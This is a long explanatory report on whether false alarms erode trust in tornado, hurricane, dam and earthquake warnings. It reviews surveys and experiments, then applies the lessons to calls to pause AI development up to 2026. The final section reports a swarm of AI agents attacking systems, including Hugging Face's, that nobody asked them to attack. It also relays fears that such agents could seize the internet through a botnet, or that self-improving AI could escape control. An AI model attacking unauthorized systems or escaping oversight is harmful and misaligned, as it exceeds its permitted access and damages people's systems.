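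Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) found the reverse in an online survey of 640 undergraduates at a large university in Nebraska. According to Lim and colleagues, students who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. The students' average estimate of the false-alarm ratio was 45 percent, which is also far too low. Many preferred to confirm the danger before sheltering, and some said they never sheltered during a warning. The sample is narrow, but the conflicting results are a reason not to rely on perceived ratios as evidence in either direction.

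### What people say false alarms do to them

Lim and colleagues also asked people how they respond after a false alarm. Almost 58 percent agreed that they were more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and half said they were more likely to prepare. But 44 percent said they were more critical of future warnings, 38 percent said they were more likely to second-guess them, and 55 percent said they were more likely to look for more information before deciding whether to act.

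These answers can't all be taken at face value. The percentages imply that at least one respondent in eight must have agreed both to follow directions and to look for more information first. Every statement began with "After receiving false alarms, I am more...", and some people agree with any statement in a survey. People are also bad at predicting how they will behave when a siren goes off at night.

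The reasons people gave for having done nothing in a past tornado are slightly better evidence, since they concern something that happened. The most common, from 1,341 people, was that they hadn't believed the storm was a threat. Another 868 said that previous experience had indicated they weren't in danger, and 459 hadn't believed the alert. The 868 come closest in this survey to describing a cry-wolf effect in themselves, though they could as easily have experienced true warnings where the tornado passed elsewhere.

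False alarms did not seem to make people angry. The researchers asked how people feel during a warning and after it proves false, on a scale they converted to run from 1 to 5. Relief rose by 1.63 points and gratitude by 1.38, while fear, uneasiness and anxiety each fell by more than one point. Anger, contempt and disgust did not change significantly. These answers are weak evidence of how people will respond to the next warning, because someone who is glad that nothing happened may still conclude that warnings are usually false.

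Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a warning should issue it. Their survey gives this only limited support, because it compared people in different counties at one time and did not follow anyone through a series of false alarms.

### Hurricanes that went elsewhere

The best-known study of how people respond to successive warnings is about hurricanes. In 1996, Bertha and then Fran prompted very similar evacuations of the South Carolina coast, but both came ashore in North Carolina. The geographer Dow (1998), in a talk on her research with Susan Cutter, described the two storms as a test of "crying wolf". If an unnecessary evacuation makes people less willing to leave again, fewer should have left for Fran. Dow and Cutter found no evidence of this, according to Dillon's *Close encounters*, an article on how near misses influence decisions about disasters.

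This design addresses the question more directly than a comparison between counties, because it covers one coast and two warnings in a single season. But it tests only one false alarm, and a town in Alabama may have dozens. People also have days to watch a hurricane on television and see why it missed them, while a tornado warning gives them minutes and no later explanation. The hurricane result is good evidence that one false alarm need not discourage people from responding, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of many.

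### How a ratio nobody notices could change behavior

If the telephone interviews are right, people in counties with more false alarms take shelter less often but don't think they have more false alarms than other counties. These findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

People may adjust to false alarms without keeping count of them. A woman who has gone down to the basement for six warnings and found the house untouched each time may be slower to go on the seventh. She may still tell an interviewer that false alarms are rare, because she thinks all six warnings were reasonable. Asking her how often false alarms happen would then not reveal the experience that changed her behavior.

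This explanation also has a problem. The official false alarm ratio barely affects what one household sees, because even true warnings leave nearly every home undamaged. People can notice a difference in the ratio only indirectly, through damage a few miles away or news reports. If repeated warnings themselves wore people down, people in counties with more warnings should be less likely to act. Lim and colleagues found that they were, if anything, slightly more likely to have acted, though the difference was not significant.

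The false alarm ratio could also affect residents through other people. After a spring of false alarms, a county official may wait longer to sound the sirens, a television forecaster may sound less urgent, and shop managers may stop sending customers to the back room. Residents would then respond less because they were getting weaker signals, even if they had no opinion about false alarms. No survey has tested this explanation.

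The counties may instead differ in some way unrelated to false alarms, such as how many people have somewhere safe to go. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in southern Georgia on one day in January 2017. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, so if overwarning makes people complacent, the survivors should have shown it. They had followed the storms closely and tried to judge their own danger. Many had no safe place to shelter, and neither of the two mobile-home parks where most of the victims died had a storm shelter.

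The 23 survivors are a small sample, and they may have been more alert than those who died. Still, their accounts show that failing to shelter is poor evidence that someone disbelieved the warning. The telephone study's regression does not account for whether a home had a basement or other refuge. If homes without one are common where false alarms are common, the regression will attribute the effect of lacking a refuge to false alarms.

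### A study that could settle it

Trainor and colleagues recommend a longitudinal study that follows the same people through a sequence of warnings and asks for their views before and after each event. Comparing each household with itself would remove the effect of fixed differences between households, such as whether they have a basement. The study would also survey people after false alarms, rather than mainly in the weeks after a real tornado.

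A better-controlled version would compare houses just inside and just outside the edge of a warned area, which can be almost identical except that one received the warning. If that warning is false, researchers could wait for the next one that covers both houses and ask both households, within a day or so, what they did. If families who had been just inside the earlier line sheltered less often than those just outside it, the earlier false alarm is the most likely reason. Laboratory experiments can assign false alarms at random, which gives even better control, but participants don't face real decisions such as whether to wake their children.

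Researchers would need about 1,600 households on each side of the line to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in sheltering from 50 to 45 percent. A typical warned area holds about 33,000 people, so they could find enough households by combining a modest number of warnings, even with a response rate as low as the telephone study's.

Sirens and television would cause the most trouble because they reach people on both sides of the warning boundary. Households outside it would have been partly exposed to the same false alarm, so the comparison would understate its effect. Researchers could reduce the problem by recording how each household heard about the warning and focusing on those that relied on phone alerts. They could then measure how much one false alarm reduces compliance. None of the existing surveys has measured this, and anyone setting a warning threshold needs it to quantify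 lost credibility.

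## Which false alarms cost trust: near misses, stated probabilities and unexplained errors

The false-alarm ratio counts all warnings without a tornado equally, whether a storm passed close by or somebody set off a siren by accident. The telephone interviews showed that people who hear the warnings distinguish between such cases. Laboratory experiments also suggest that warnings that give a probability lose some credibility after errors, but less than flat instructions do.

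### Five kinds of false alarm

A sensible listener would draw a different conclusion from each of these:

| Kind | Example | What it suggests about the next warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound warning that didn't come true | A rotating storm produces no tornado | Very little, if the forecaster claimed only a chance |
| Near miss | The tornado touches down just outside the warned area | The forecaster can recognize real danger |
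| Malfunction | A repair crew sets off the siren | The equipment may fail again |
| Lie | The shepherd boy wants company | The boy isn't worth listening to |
| Averted disaster | The villagers' noise scares the wolf away | The warning worked |

The phrase "cry wolf" is used for both lies and honest mistakes. In the version of Aesop's fable that LeClerc (2014) quotes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a psychology dissertation, the boy is lying and the moral is about what happens to liars. Roulston and Smith's boy is honest but unsure. Villagers are right to ignore a known liar, but an honest boy whose warnings come true as often as he says they will has given them no reason to ignore him.

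Barnes and colleagues argued in 2007 that classifying warnings only as right or wrong is too crude, and proposed counting close calls separately from false alarms. People who watch a tornado pass just outside the warned area are unlikely to think that forecasters imagined the danger, even though the warning officially counts as false.

Dillon's research on hurricanes suggests that whether a near miss makes people more careful depends on how they remember it. Those who remember that disaster nearly struck tend to prepare for the next storm, while those who remember coming through unharmed tend to feel safer.

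Averted disasters are the hardest to recognize. Tornado researchers can ignore this problem because sheltering does nothing to a tornado. But in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, villagers who run up the hill shouting may scare off the wolf before they see it. They then find only the boy and his sheep, as if he had lied. When a response can prevent the disaster, the better people respond to warnings, the more false alarms will appear in the records. Somebody who was simply wrong can also claim to have prevented a disaster, so the villagers need independent evidence, such as tracks in the mud. A pause in AI development that prevented a catastrophe would leave the same ambiguous record.

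People can forgive a sound warning that came to nothing, even an expensive one. In 1976, officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe, but the major eruption they feared never came. Scientists argued over the decision at the time. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of when to raise volcano alerts, people later came to see the evacuation as justified, while failures to warn before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari drew lasting criticism.

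### Eight false sirens in Carnation

Carnation, Washington, a farming town of just over 2,000 people, lies downstream of a 200-foot dam that holds drinking water for Seattle. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could hit the town, and residents would have at most an hour to leave. Sirens sound every Wednesday at noon as a test. Locals learn as children to head for higher ground if they hear them at any other time.

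On a Tuesday in July 2020, a crew working on a dam-failure warning system accidentally set off the sirens and a loudspeaker message that the dam had failed, according to an article in Nautilus. Cars jammed the roads. Collienne Becker, a resident, tried to drive out, then went home to await her fate. A man in a passing car told her he had seen a Facebook post suggesting that the alarm was false, and a sheriff confirmed that it was.

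Carnation had eight false alarms in the four years to spring 2024. Becker said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor, Jim Ribail, said he drove to the evacuation site whenever the sirens sounded and found that "nobody's coming up".

Nobody counted who left town, so the change from a traffic jam to an empty hillside may overstate the cry-wolf effect. People may have driven elsewhere, as most did in 2020, or read online that the alarm was false. Some residents also became better prepared. The director of the senior center said her organization now understands the evacuation plan better.

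Residents' doubts are partly reasonable. The sirens had been going off by mistake about twice a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the dam has one chance in 10,000 of failing in any year. Then only about one unscheduled siren in 20,000 would be real. Leaving would still make sense for anyone who would drown if they stayed and the dam had failed. At Ugarov's $11.13 million per life, avoiding a 1-in-20,000 chance of death is worth about $560, far more than an hour's drive costs. But with an hour's notice, spending five minutes checking first is also sensible.

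Automatic systems can fail like this without human action. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent the country's first public earthquake alert to over a million people, according to Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*.

### Probabilities and flat instructions

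Most warnings are judgments about an uncertain event rather than lies or malfunctions, and whoever issues them can choose whether to state the odds. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested how this choice affects what people do.

In the experiment, 240 students played a game of 100 rounds. In each round, a player received 150 tokens and then either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half the players and 75 for the other half. The chance of the loss changed every round and averaged 50 percent. Under the cost–loss rule, players should pay whenever that chance is above 25 percent in the first group and 75 percent in the second.

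Each group contained four sets of 30 players. One set saw no forecast, one saw the exact probability for the round, and one saw only the advice "take the cost" or "take the risk", which followed the cost–loss rule. The last set saw both the probability and the advice.

A player without a forecast should always pay when the cost is 25 and always take the risk when it is 75. This is the default action in the table, which shows how often players chose correctly.

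| Forecast | Left the default when they should: cost 75 | Left the default when they should: cost 25 | Kept the default when they should: cost 75 | Kept the default when they should: cost 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 28% | 77% | 70% |
| Probability | 88% | 94% | 81% | 78% |
| Advice | 62% | 68% | 86% | 87% |
| Both | 82% | 91% | 83% | 83% |

Advice alone was the best way to keep people on their default, but a probability was much better at moving them off it. When the cost was 75 and the danger was high enough to justify paying, players paid 62 percent of the time with only the advice and 88 percent with only the probability. Giving them both captured most of the gains. Yet the advice to pay was right seven times out of eight, if the probabilities were spread evenly between zero and one, as the paper's benchmark figures imply.

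Bolton and Katok tested whether past errors were responsible by estimating how the odds of leaving the default changed with the number of forecasts that had already proved wrong. Each wrong forecast multiplied the odds of following a forecast to leave the default by about 0.93 for players who saw probabilities and 0.90 for players who saw only advice. If a player would otherwise follow such a forecast 80 percent of the time, ten more errors would lower that to about 67 percent with probabilities and 57 percent with advice alone, everything else equal. The actual decline was smaller, because players also learned to use the forecasts better during the game.

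The errors Bolton and Katok counted include both false alarms and losses that struck after a forecast had favored taking the risk. When the cost was 75, these losses made up about nine in ten of the errors, again assuming evenly spread probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a forecaster who is often wrong loses influence, and loses more by giving flat advice, but it is weaker evidence about false alarms alone.

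In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) directly varied how often false alarms occurred. Their analysis covered 354 students, who played road managers. On each of 60 nights, the students decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt when the chance of a freeze reached 20 percent. A computer aid recommended salting when that chance reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. Half of these groups also saw the probability of a freeze, and a control group had no aid.

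LeClerc's dissertation gives the full results. The last two columns compare how often players made the recommended choice with how often the control group made it without advice, so 1.00 means the advice had no effect.

| Threshold | Nights with advice to salt | False-alarm ratio | Freezes missed, of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
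| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Summaries of this study differ because compliance fell at both high and low false-alarm rates. The Society for Risk Analysis's press release, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015), stressed that players were less likely to follow the advice when nine more false alarms raised the rate from 64 to 68 percent. According to LeClerc and Joslyn's abstract, very low false-alarm rates also led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference.

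A four-point rise in the ratio probably doesn't explain the drop by itself. At the 10 percent threshold, the aid recommended salting on 56 of 60 nights, so it barely helped players tell one night from another. At 40 percent, it missed most of the freezes. Moving the threshold changed both false alarms and misses, so this experiment can't separate their effects either.

Showing the probability helped more than adjusting the threshold. With the threshold at 20 percent, showing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of players' decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night. Raising the threshold to 30 percent without showing the probability cut it only to $1,033, not a significant change.

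Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, separated false alarms from missed events. They recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom for an online game of ten imaginary seasons. In each season, participants saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60 percent or higher. They stated how much of their 500 points they would spend on protection. Without protection, they lost everything in an extreme season.

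A third of the participants received accurate forecasts. Another third often received forecasts that overstated the risk, and 58 percent of their warnings proved false, compared with 25 percent in the accurate group. The rest often received forecasts that understated the risk. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast, so any difference in offers between the groups came from their experience in earlier seasons.

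| Earlier forecasts | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed events | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms therefore reduced people's response to the next warning by about 8 percent, a smaller cry-wolf effect than the false alarms justified. In the false-alarm group, a warning meant a 44 percent chance of an extreme season on average, compared with 73 percent in the accurate group. Someone who had worked this out and cared only about average winnings would have offered 145 points less, but people offered only 25 less. They were slow to lose trust in the warnings, though nine seasons gave them little time to learn.

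Participants were also slow to regain trust. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as false alarms in the last three. But the stated probability still influenced participants more than the history of false alarms did. Even after many false alarms, they offered more when the forecast gave a higher chance of extreme weather.

### A 5 percent chance of wolf

Spartz (2022), also known as Kat Woods, doubts that stating a probability protects whoever gives a warning. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers come running the first time, find no wolf and decide that the boy is an alarmist. The second time, only some of them come. The third time, nobody does, and the wolf eats them all. The moral is that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe and should not blame whoever raised them.

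The arithmetic supports this. If the boy's probability p is accurate, the chance of n cries in a row without a wolf is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a boy cries wolf twice, each time saying there is a 5 percent chance that a wolf is there. If his estimates are reliable, the chance that both cries are false alarms is 0.95², or about 0.90. If his cries mean nothing, both are certain to be false alarms. Two false alarms therefore multiply the odds that he is reliable, rather than useless, by only 0.9, and it takes about 14 to halve those odds. If he had said he was 90 percent sure each time, two false alarms would multiply the odds by 0.01. Someone who shouts "wolf" without giving a number invites listeners to assume he is nearly certain, which may be why warnings without a stated probability lose credibility faster.

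PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, compares issuing a warning to buying fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. The comparison holds for one warning but not for a long series. If the boy who cried wolf gave a 5 percent chance each time and no wolf came after 60 warnings, the villagers would be right to doubt his number, because an accurate forecaster would have such a run less than 5 percent of the time.

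The experiments give less support to another of the parable's assumptions, that people hear "a 5 percent chance of wolf" as "there is a wolf". Players who saw probabilities lost some confidence after errors but kept responding to the numbers. With rare dangers, the larger problem was that players weren't worried enough by the numbers.

In another of LeClerc's road-salting experiments, players could spend $2,000 on special salt against a rare drop to 0°F, which would otherwise cost them $12,000. The salt was worth buying if the chance of such a drop was above about 17 percent. When the chance was 31 percent, only 29 percent of players who saw that number bought the salt, compared with 83 percent of those who saw only a forecast low of 2°F. A third group saw that the odds were 13.5 times greater than on a typical winter night, and 91 percent of them bought it. But 41 percent of players who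 saw odds in this format also bought the salt when the chance was 10 percent, too low to justify it.

However, these players saw the probability on a screen just before they decided. Spartz worries mainly that the media will drop it. If they do, the public gets something closer to Bolton and Katok's advice without a probability, which was less effective at getting people to change their default choice and lost more credibility after errors. Warnings about AI face the same risk when headlines shorten them.

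In a comment on the parable, Michael Plant distinguishes a boy who says there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf from one who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5 percent. Villagers who panic at the first boy have misunderstood him, but they can reasonably ignore the second, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms. A tornado warning is like the second boy's shout because it states no probability. The eruption study suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk instead, as fire-danger ratings do.

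Another commenter quotes a version in which the boy hears rustling, puts the chance of a wolf at 10 percent and keeps quiet. He does this three times, keeping his credibility but never using it to warn anyone, and on the third the wolf eats him and the flock.

### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

According to the University College London note, people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. The note cites no study for this. Two of the works it lists, Simmons and Sutter's casualty study and Trainor and colleagues' interviews, did not compare people who had received an explanation with people who had not. The note also lists a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who threatened people with painful shocks and then canceled them. Nautilus reports that each false alarm made the warnings less credible.

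Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Insurance Journal (2023) that if officials don't tell people they are safe, "they're left to do their own information seeking". In January 2018, Hawaii residents waited 38 minutes for officials to correct a false phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile. Some learned the truth sooner from a congresswoman's posts online. In a survey afterwards, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be readier to act on the next missile alert.

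Carnation is a counterexample to the note's claim. Officials explained the first false siren on the day it happened, and the head of Seattle's water utility later admitted to residents that the utility had failed them. Becker still says she doesn't trust the alarm. The explanation was that the system could go off by accident, which is a good reason to doubt the next siren until someone repairs the system. An explanation should help more after a justified warning or a near miss, when it can show people that the danger was real.

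Experiments on explaining a warning in advance are not encouraging. In a second study, of 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some players exactly how the game calculated its advice, but these players were not significantly more likely to follow it. The explanation reduced the damage from each wrong forecast by about 40 percent, but showing the probability reduced it by about 64 percent, and doing both was no better than showing the probability alone. LeClerc also found that explaining how the salting aid worked made no difference, and players followed the aid for only three nights on average before they abandoned it.

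Neither experiment tested the effect of explaining a particular error after it happened. The Weather Service could run that test cheaply, since it already checks every tornado warning against damage reports. After a false alarm, it could send a short account of what forecasters saw to a random half of the households in the warned area. After the next warning, it could ask both halves what they did.

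## Calls to pause AI and the charge of crying wolf

By 2026, critics were accusing people who warn about AI of having cried wolf. The charge mostly fails under the strict definition of a false alarm. The best-known pause calls before September 2026 gave no date for the harm they warned of, so nobody can show they were wrong, and the clearest dated warning does not expire until September 2027. Many people remember the earlier calls as false alarms anyway, and it is hard to tell whether that has weakened the response to newer ones.

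### Four calls in three and a half years

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether society should risk a flood of machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs and the loss of control of civilization, but did not say when any of these might happen.

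More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to The Guardian (2023). Somebody had maliciously added false names before the launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's open letter* (2023). No company paused. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, said six months later that he hadn't expected it to stop them, because competition had locked executives in a "race to the bottom".

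The Future of Life Institute released another appeal on October 22, 2025, and again nobody paused. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at practically every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute told its newsletter readers that almost 65,000 people had signed, including eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement lists dangers ranging from lost jobs to human extinction. Its only mention of timing is that companies hope to build superintelligence "in the coming decade".

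On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, warned in *When AI builds itself* about "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote "We are not there yet" and labeled that stage "20XX?" on their timeline. They wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow or pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would be hard to check because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

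Anthropic had not asked anyone to stop in June, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public. Clark had been more definite about timing a month earlier, when he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He gave no date for the harm that might follow. In July the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, asked for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

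By September, people at the top of the industry were voicing their worries in public. On September 6, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Within days, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He also warned that advanced systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Hendershott, 2026, *The Boy Who Cried AI*).

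Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on September 12. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

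Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slower pace, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

None of them proposed a full stop. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such evaluators had begun work, and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The one known partial pause came before his first essay. OpenAI suspended parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Because OpenAI was responding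 to an accident inside the company, its pause is weak evidence of what calls for a pause can achieve.

| Warning | Feared event | By when | Did anyone pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilization, among other harms | No date | No |
| Statement, October 2025 | Harms up to human extinction | No date | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI that builds its successors escapes control | No date | No, and Anthropic would only if others did |
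| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | No |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents take over the internet | March to September 2027 | No halt; Anthropic let in evaluators |

### Which of these could be false alarms

The Weather Service can declare a tornado warning false because the warning covers a stated area and time. The first three AI warnings in the table have no time limit, so no number of years without the predicted harm can make them false.

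The same vagueness prevents anyone from proving the warnings right. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a small case of the loss of control that the 2023 signatories feared. A supporter could count it as a hit, a cautious observer as a near miss, and a critic as an ordinary software failure, and the letter is too vague to show which of them is right. No one can calculate a false-alarm ratio for people who give undated warnings, but those people also can't build a record of having been right.

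A warning with a date is still hard to check if the forecaster gives it a low probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years at 10 percent. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2036, that will be the outcome he thought most likely. Geoffrey Hinton forecast in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast could still come true as late as 2043.

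Amodei's warning comes closest to a tornado warning because it has a specific event and an end date, September 12, 2027. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet by then, and only if it were as badly aligned as the one in the summer. If no takeover happens, he can fairly reply that he was describing an ability. Checking that claim would require a test, such as letting agents loose on a sealed copy of a large network.

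Most people will probably judge him by whether the internet still works. The summary at the top of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave the early end of his range, "as soon as six months from now", and left out the condition about alignment. Kat Woods feared this kind of shortening when she wrote about the boy who cried "5 percent chance of wolf".

If companies slow down and September 2027 passes without a disaster, Amodei could say the slowdown prevented one. That defense doesn't work for the 2023 letter, because companies went on to train systems well beyond GPT-4. A pause therefore can't be the reason civilization is still under human control.

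### Why people remember false alarms that weren't

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes the 2023 letter as a call to pause before runaway AI destroyed humanity, and notes that three years later "humans are still around". The letter gave no date for a catastrophe. But its signatories wanted laboratories to pause immediately, and people who demand immediate action seem to believe that the danger is close. The only period mentioned in the letter, six months, was the length of the proposed pause, but readers may well have remembered it as the time left before disaster.

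The letter also set GPT-4 as the limit, and companies exceeded it many times without a catastrophe. In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a conference that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because people were discounting their predictions as each new system came out and the world didn't end.

People who reason that way are partly right, because every uneventful release is some evidence that the danger was lower than the signatories thought. But the evidence is weak, as it was with the boy's 5 percent warnings. Ten releases that each carried a 1 percent chance of disaster would all pass safely about 90 percent of the time.

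A demand for a rule is also different from a forecast. A town that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour doesn't expect every driver going 31 to crash. Still, some advocates made the two easier to confuse by setting very low limits. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations, including a commitment to pause work on any that developers could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Companies had already passed that level, so the proposal looked outdated almost at once.

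Some of the damage came from other people worried about AI. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to align stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He objected that the call came too early to be useful, which doesn't make it false, but listeners may confuse the two. In January, he had complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and he wrote that a backlash was inevitable.

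### The charge in its makers' words

Ioan Marc Jones (2026), a freelance writer, made the accusation in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, on the website of Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against the AI industry. "Tech Bros have long been crying wolf," he wrote, "and increasingly the public do not know what to believe." He calls the practice "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. He also thinks the press repeats round numbers, such as a 10 percent chance of extinction, without asking where they come from.

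Jones lists warnings of lost jobs, "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and writes that none of it has come to pass. His source for the imminent risks is a news story about the May 2023 statement on extinction, a single sentence that gives no timeframe. The failures he can date are broken promises rather than false alarms. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These are a fair reason to distrust technology executives, but they don't show that warnings about AI tend to be wrong.

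Anne Hendershott's essay in the Catholic magazine Crisis is about people who have heard too many warnings about other things, including the pandemic, climate change and cryptocurrency. She still lives in a hundred-year-old house on the shore that, by her account, Al Gore once said would be lost to the sea, though her flood insurance costs far more than it used to. "The wolf has been promised so many times that even sincere warnings sound false," she writes. She acknowledges that the people warning about AI may be right.

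Hendershott's account is the closest to what tornado researchers mean by a cry-wolf effect. If she is right, epidemiologists and climate campaigners caused much of the distrust, and people who warn about AI could do little to remove it by avoiding false alarms of their own. The tornado surveys make this plausible, since Lim and colleagues found almost no relation between how often local warnings had been false and how often people thought they had been.

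In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller goes back further, listing eminent people who predicted the end of civilization. They include H. G. Wells and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably toward a strategic nuclear war. These are better examples than spam because they are warnings of catastrophe by serious people. But they concern how governments behave with weapons, so their relevance to AI depends on how similar the two dangers are.

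President Trump made the bluntest attack. On September 14 he phoned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speaker at a technology conference. According to *Who owns the AI alarm?* (Specht, 2026), Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy". The Associated Press reported that he also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He was accusing people who warn about AI of lying, a charge that doesn't depend on any earlier false alarm and that a better forecasting record would not rebut.

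### Replies to the charge

One reply to the charge is to ask for an example. Around the end of 2024, a writer who worries about AI risk asked Twitter users for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since failed, and none of the replies contained one. The search wasn't thorough, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared the writer's views. Still, critics have an obvious motive to point to such a prediction, and Jones and Hendershott didn't cite one either.

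The same writer conceded that some activists overstate things and that they can't excuse themselves forever by saying they never gave a date. If AI able to disempower humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035, the writer thinks it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. This concession is sensible, and more people who warn about AI could make a similar one.

Another reply is that Mueller's history of failed doomsday warnings is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to record a warning that came true. As Orsi (2026) puts it in *So, what's the beef with AI?*, people who shrug off such predictions will "be wrong exactly once". The history is better evidence about smaller disasters, such as a world war or the loss of the internet, because plenty of people would survive to record whether the warnings were right. Orsi himself doesn't take talk of extinction within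 ten years very seriously, and thinks that much milder outcomes would be bad enough.

Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says in the group's *Statement* (2026) that nobody can really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, a critic who has spent years analyzing executives' manifestos, similarly grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still objects to letting companies police themselves.

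Greer can consistently distrust the companies and believe AI is dangerous if there is evidence of danger from other sources. Fight for the Future wants lawmakers to get that evidence from independent experts and affected communities, and outside investigators have examined the Hugging Face attack. Jones ends up nearly agreeing with her, writing that the threat "is very real" and naming AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure.

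The columnist Thomas Friedman embraced the charge of crying wolf in *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (2026), which begins with Trump's early assurance that the coronavirus would "miraculously" go away by April. As this example shows, officials also make the opposite error, telling people that all is clear before a disaster, and the public can remember that too.

### Concern has not fallen

If repeated warnings had worn people out, concern about AI should have fallen as the calls accumulated. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, before the open letter, to 52 percent in August 2023, after it, and was still 50 percent in 2025.

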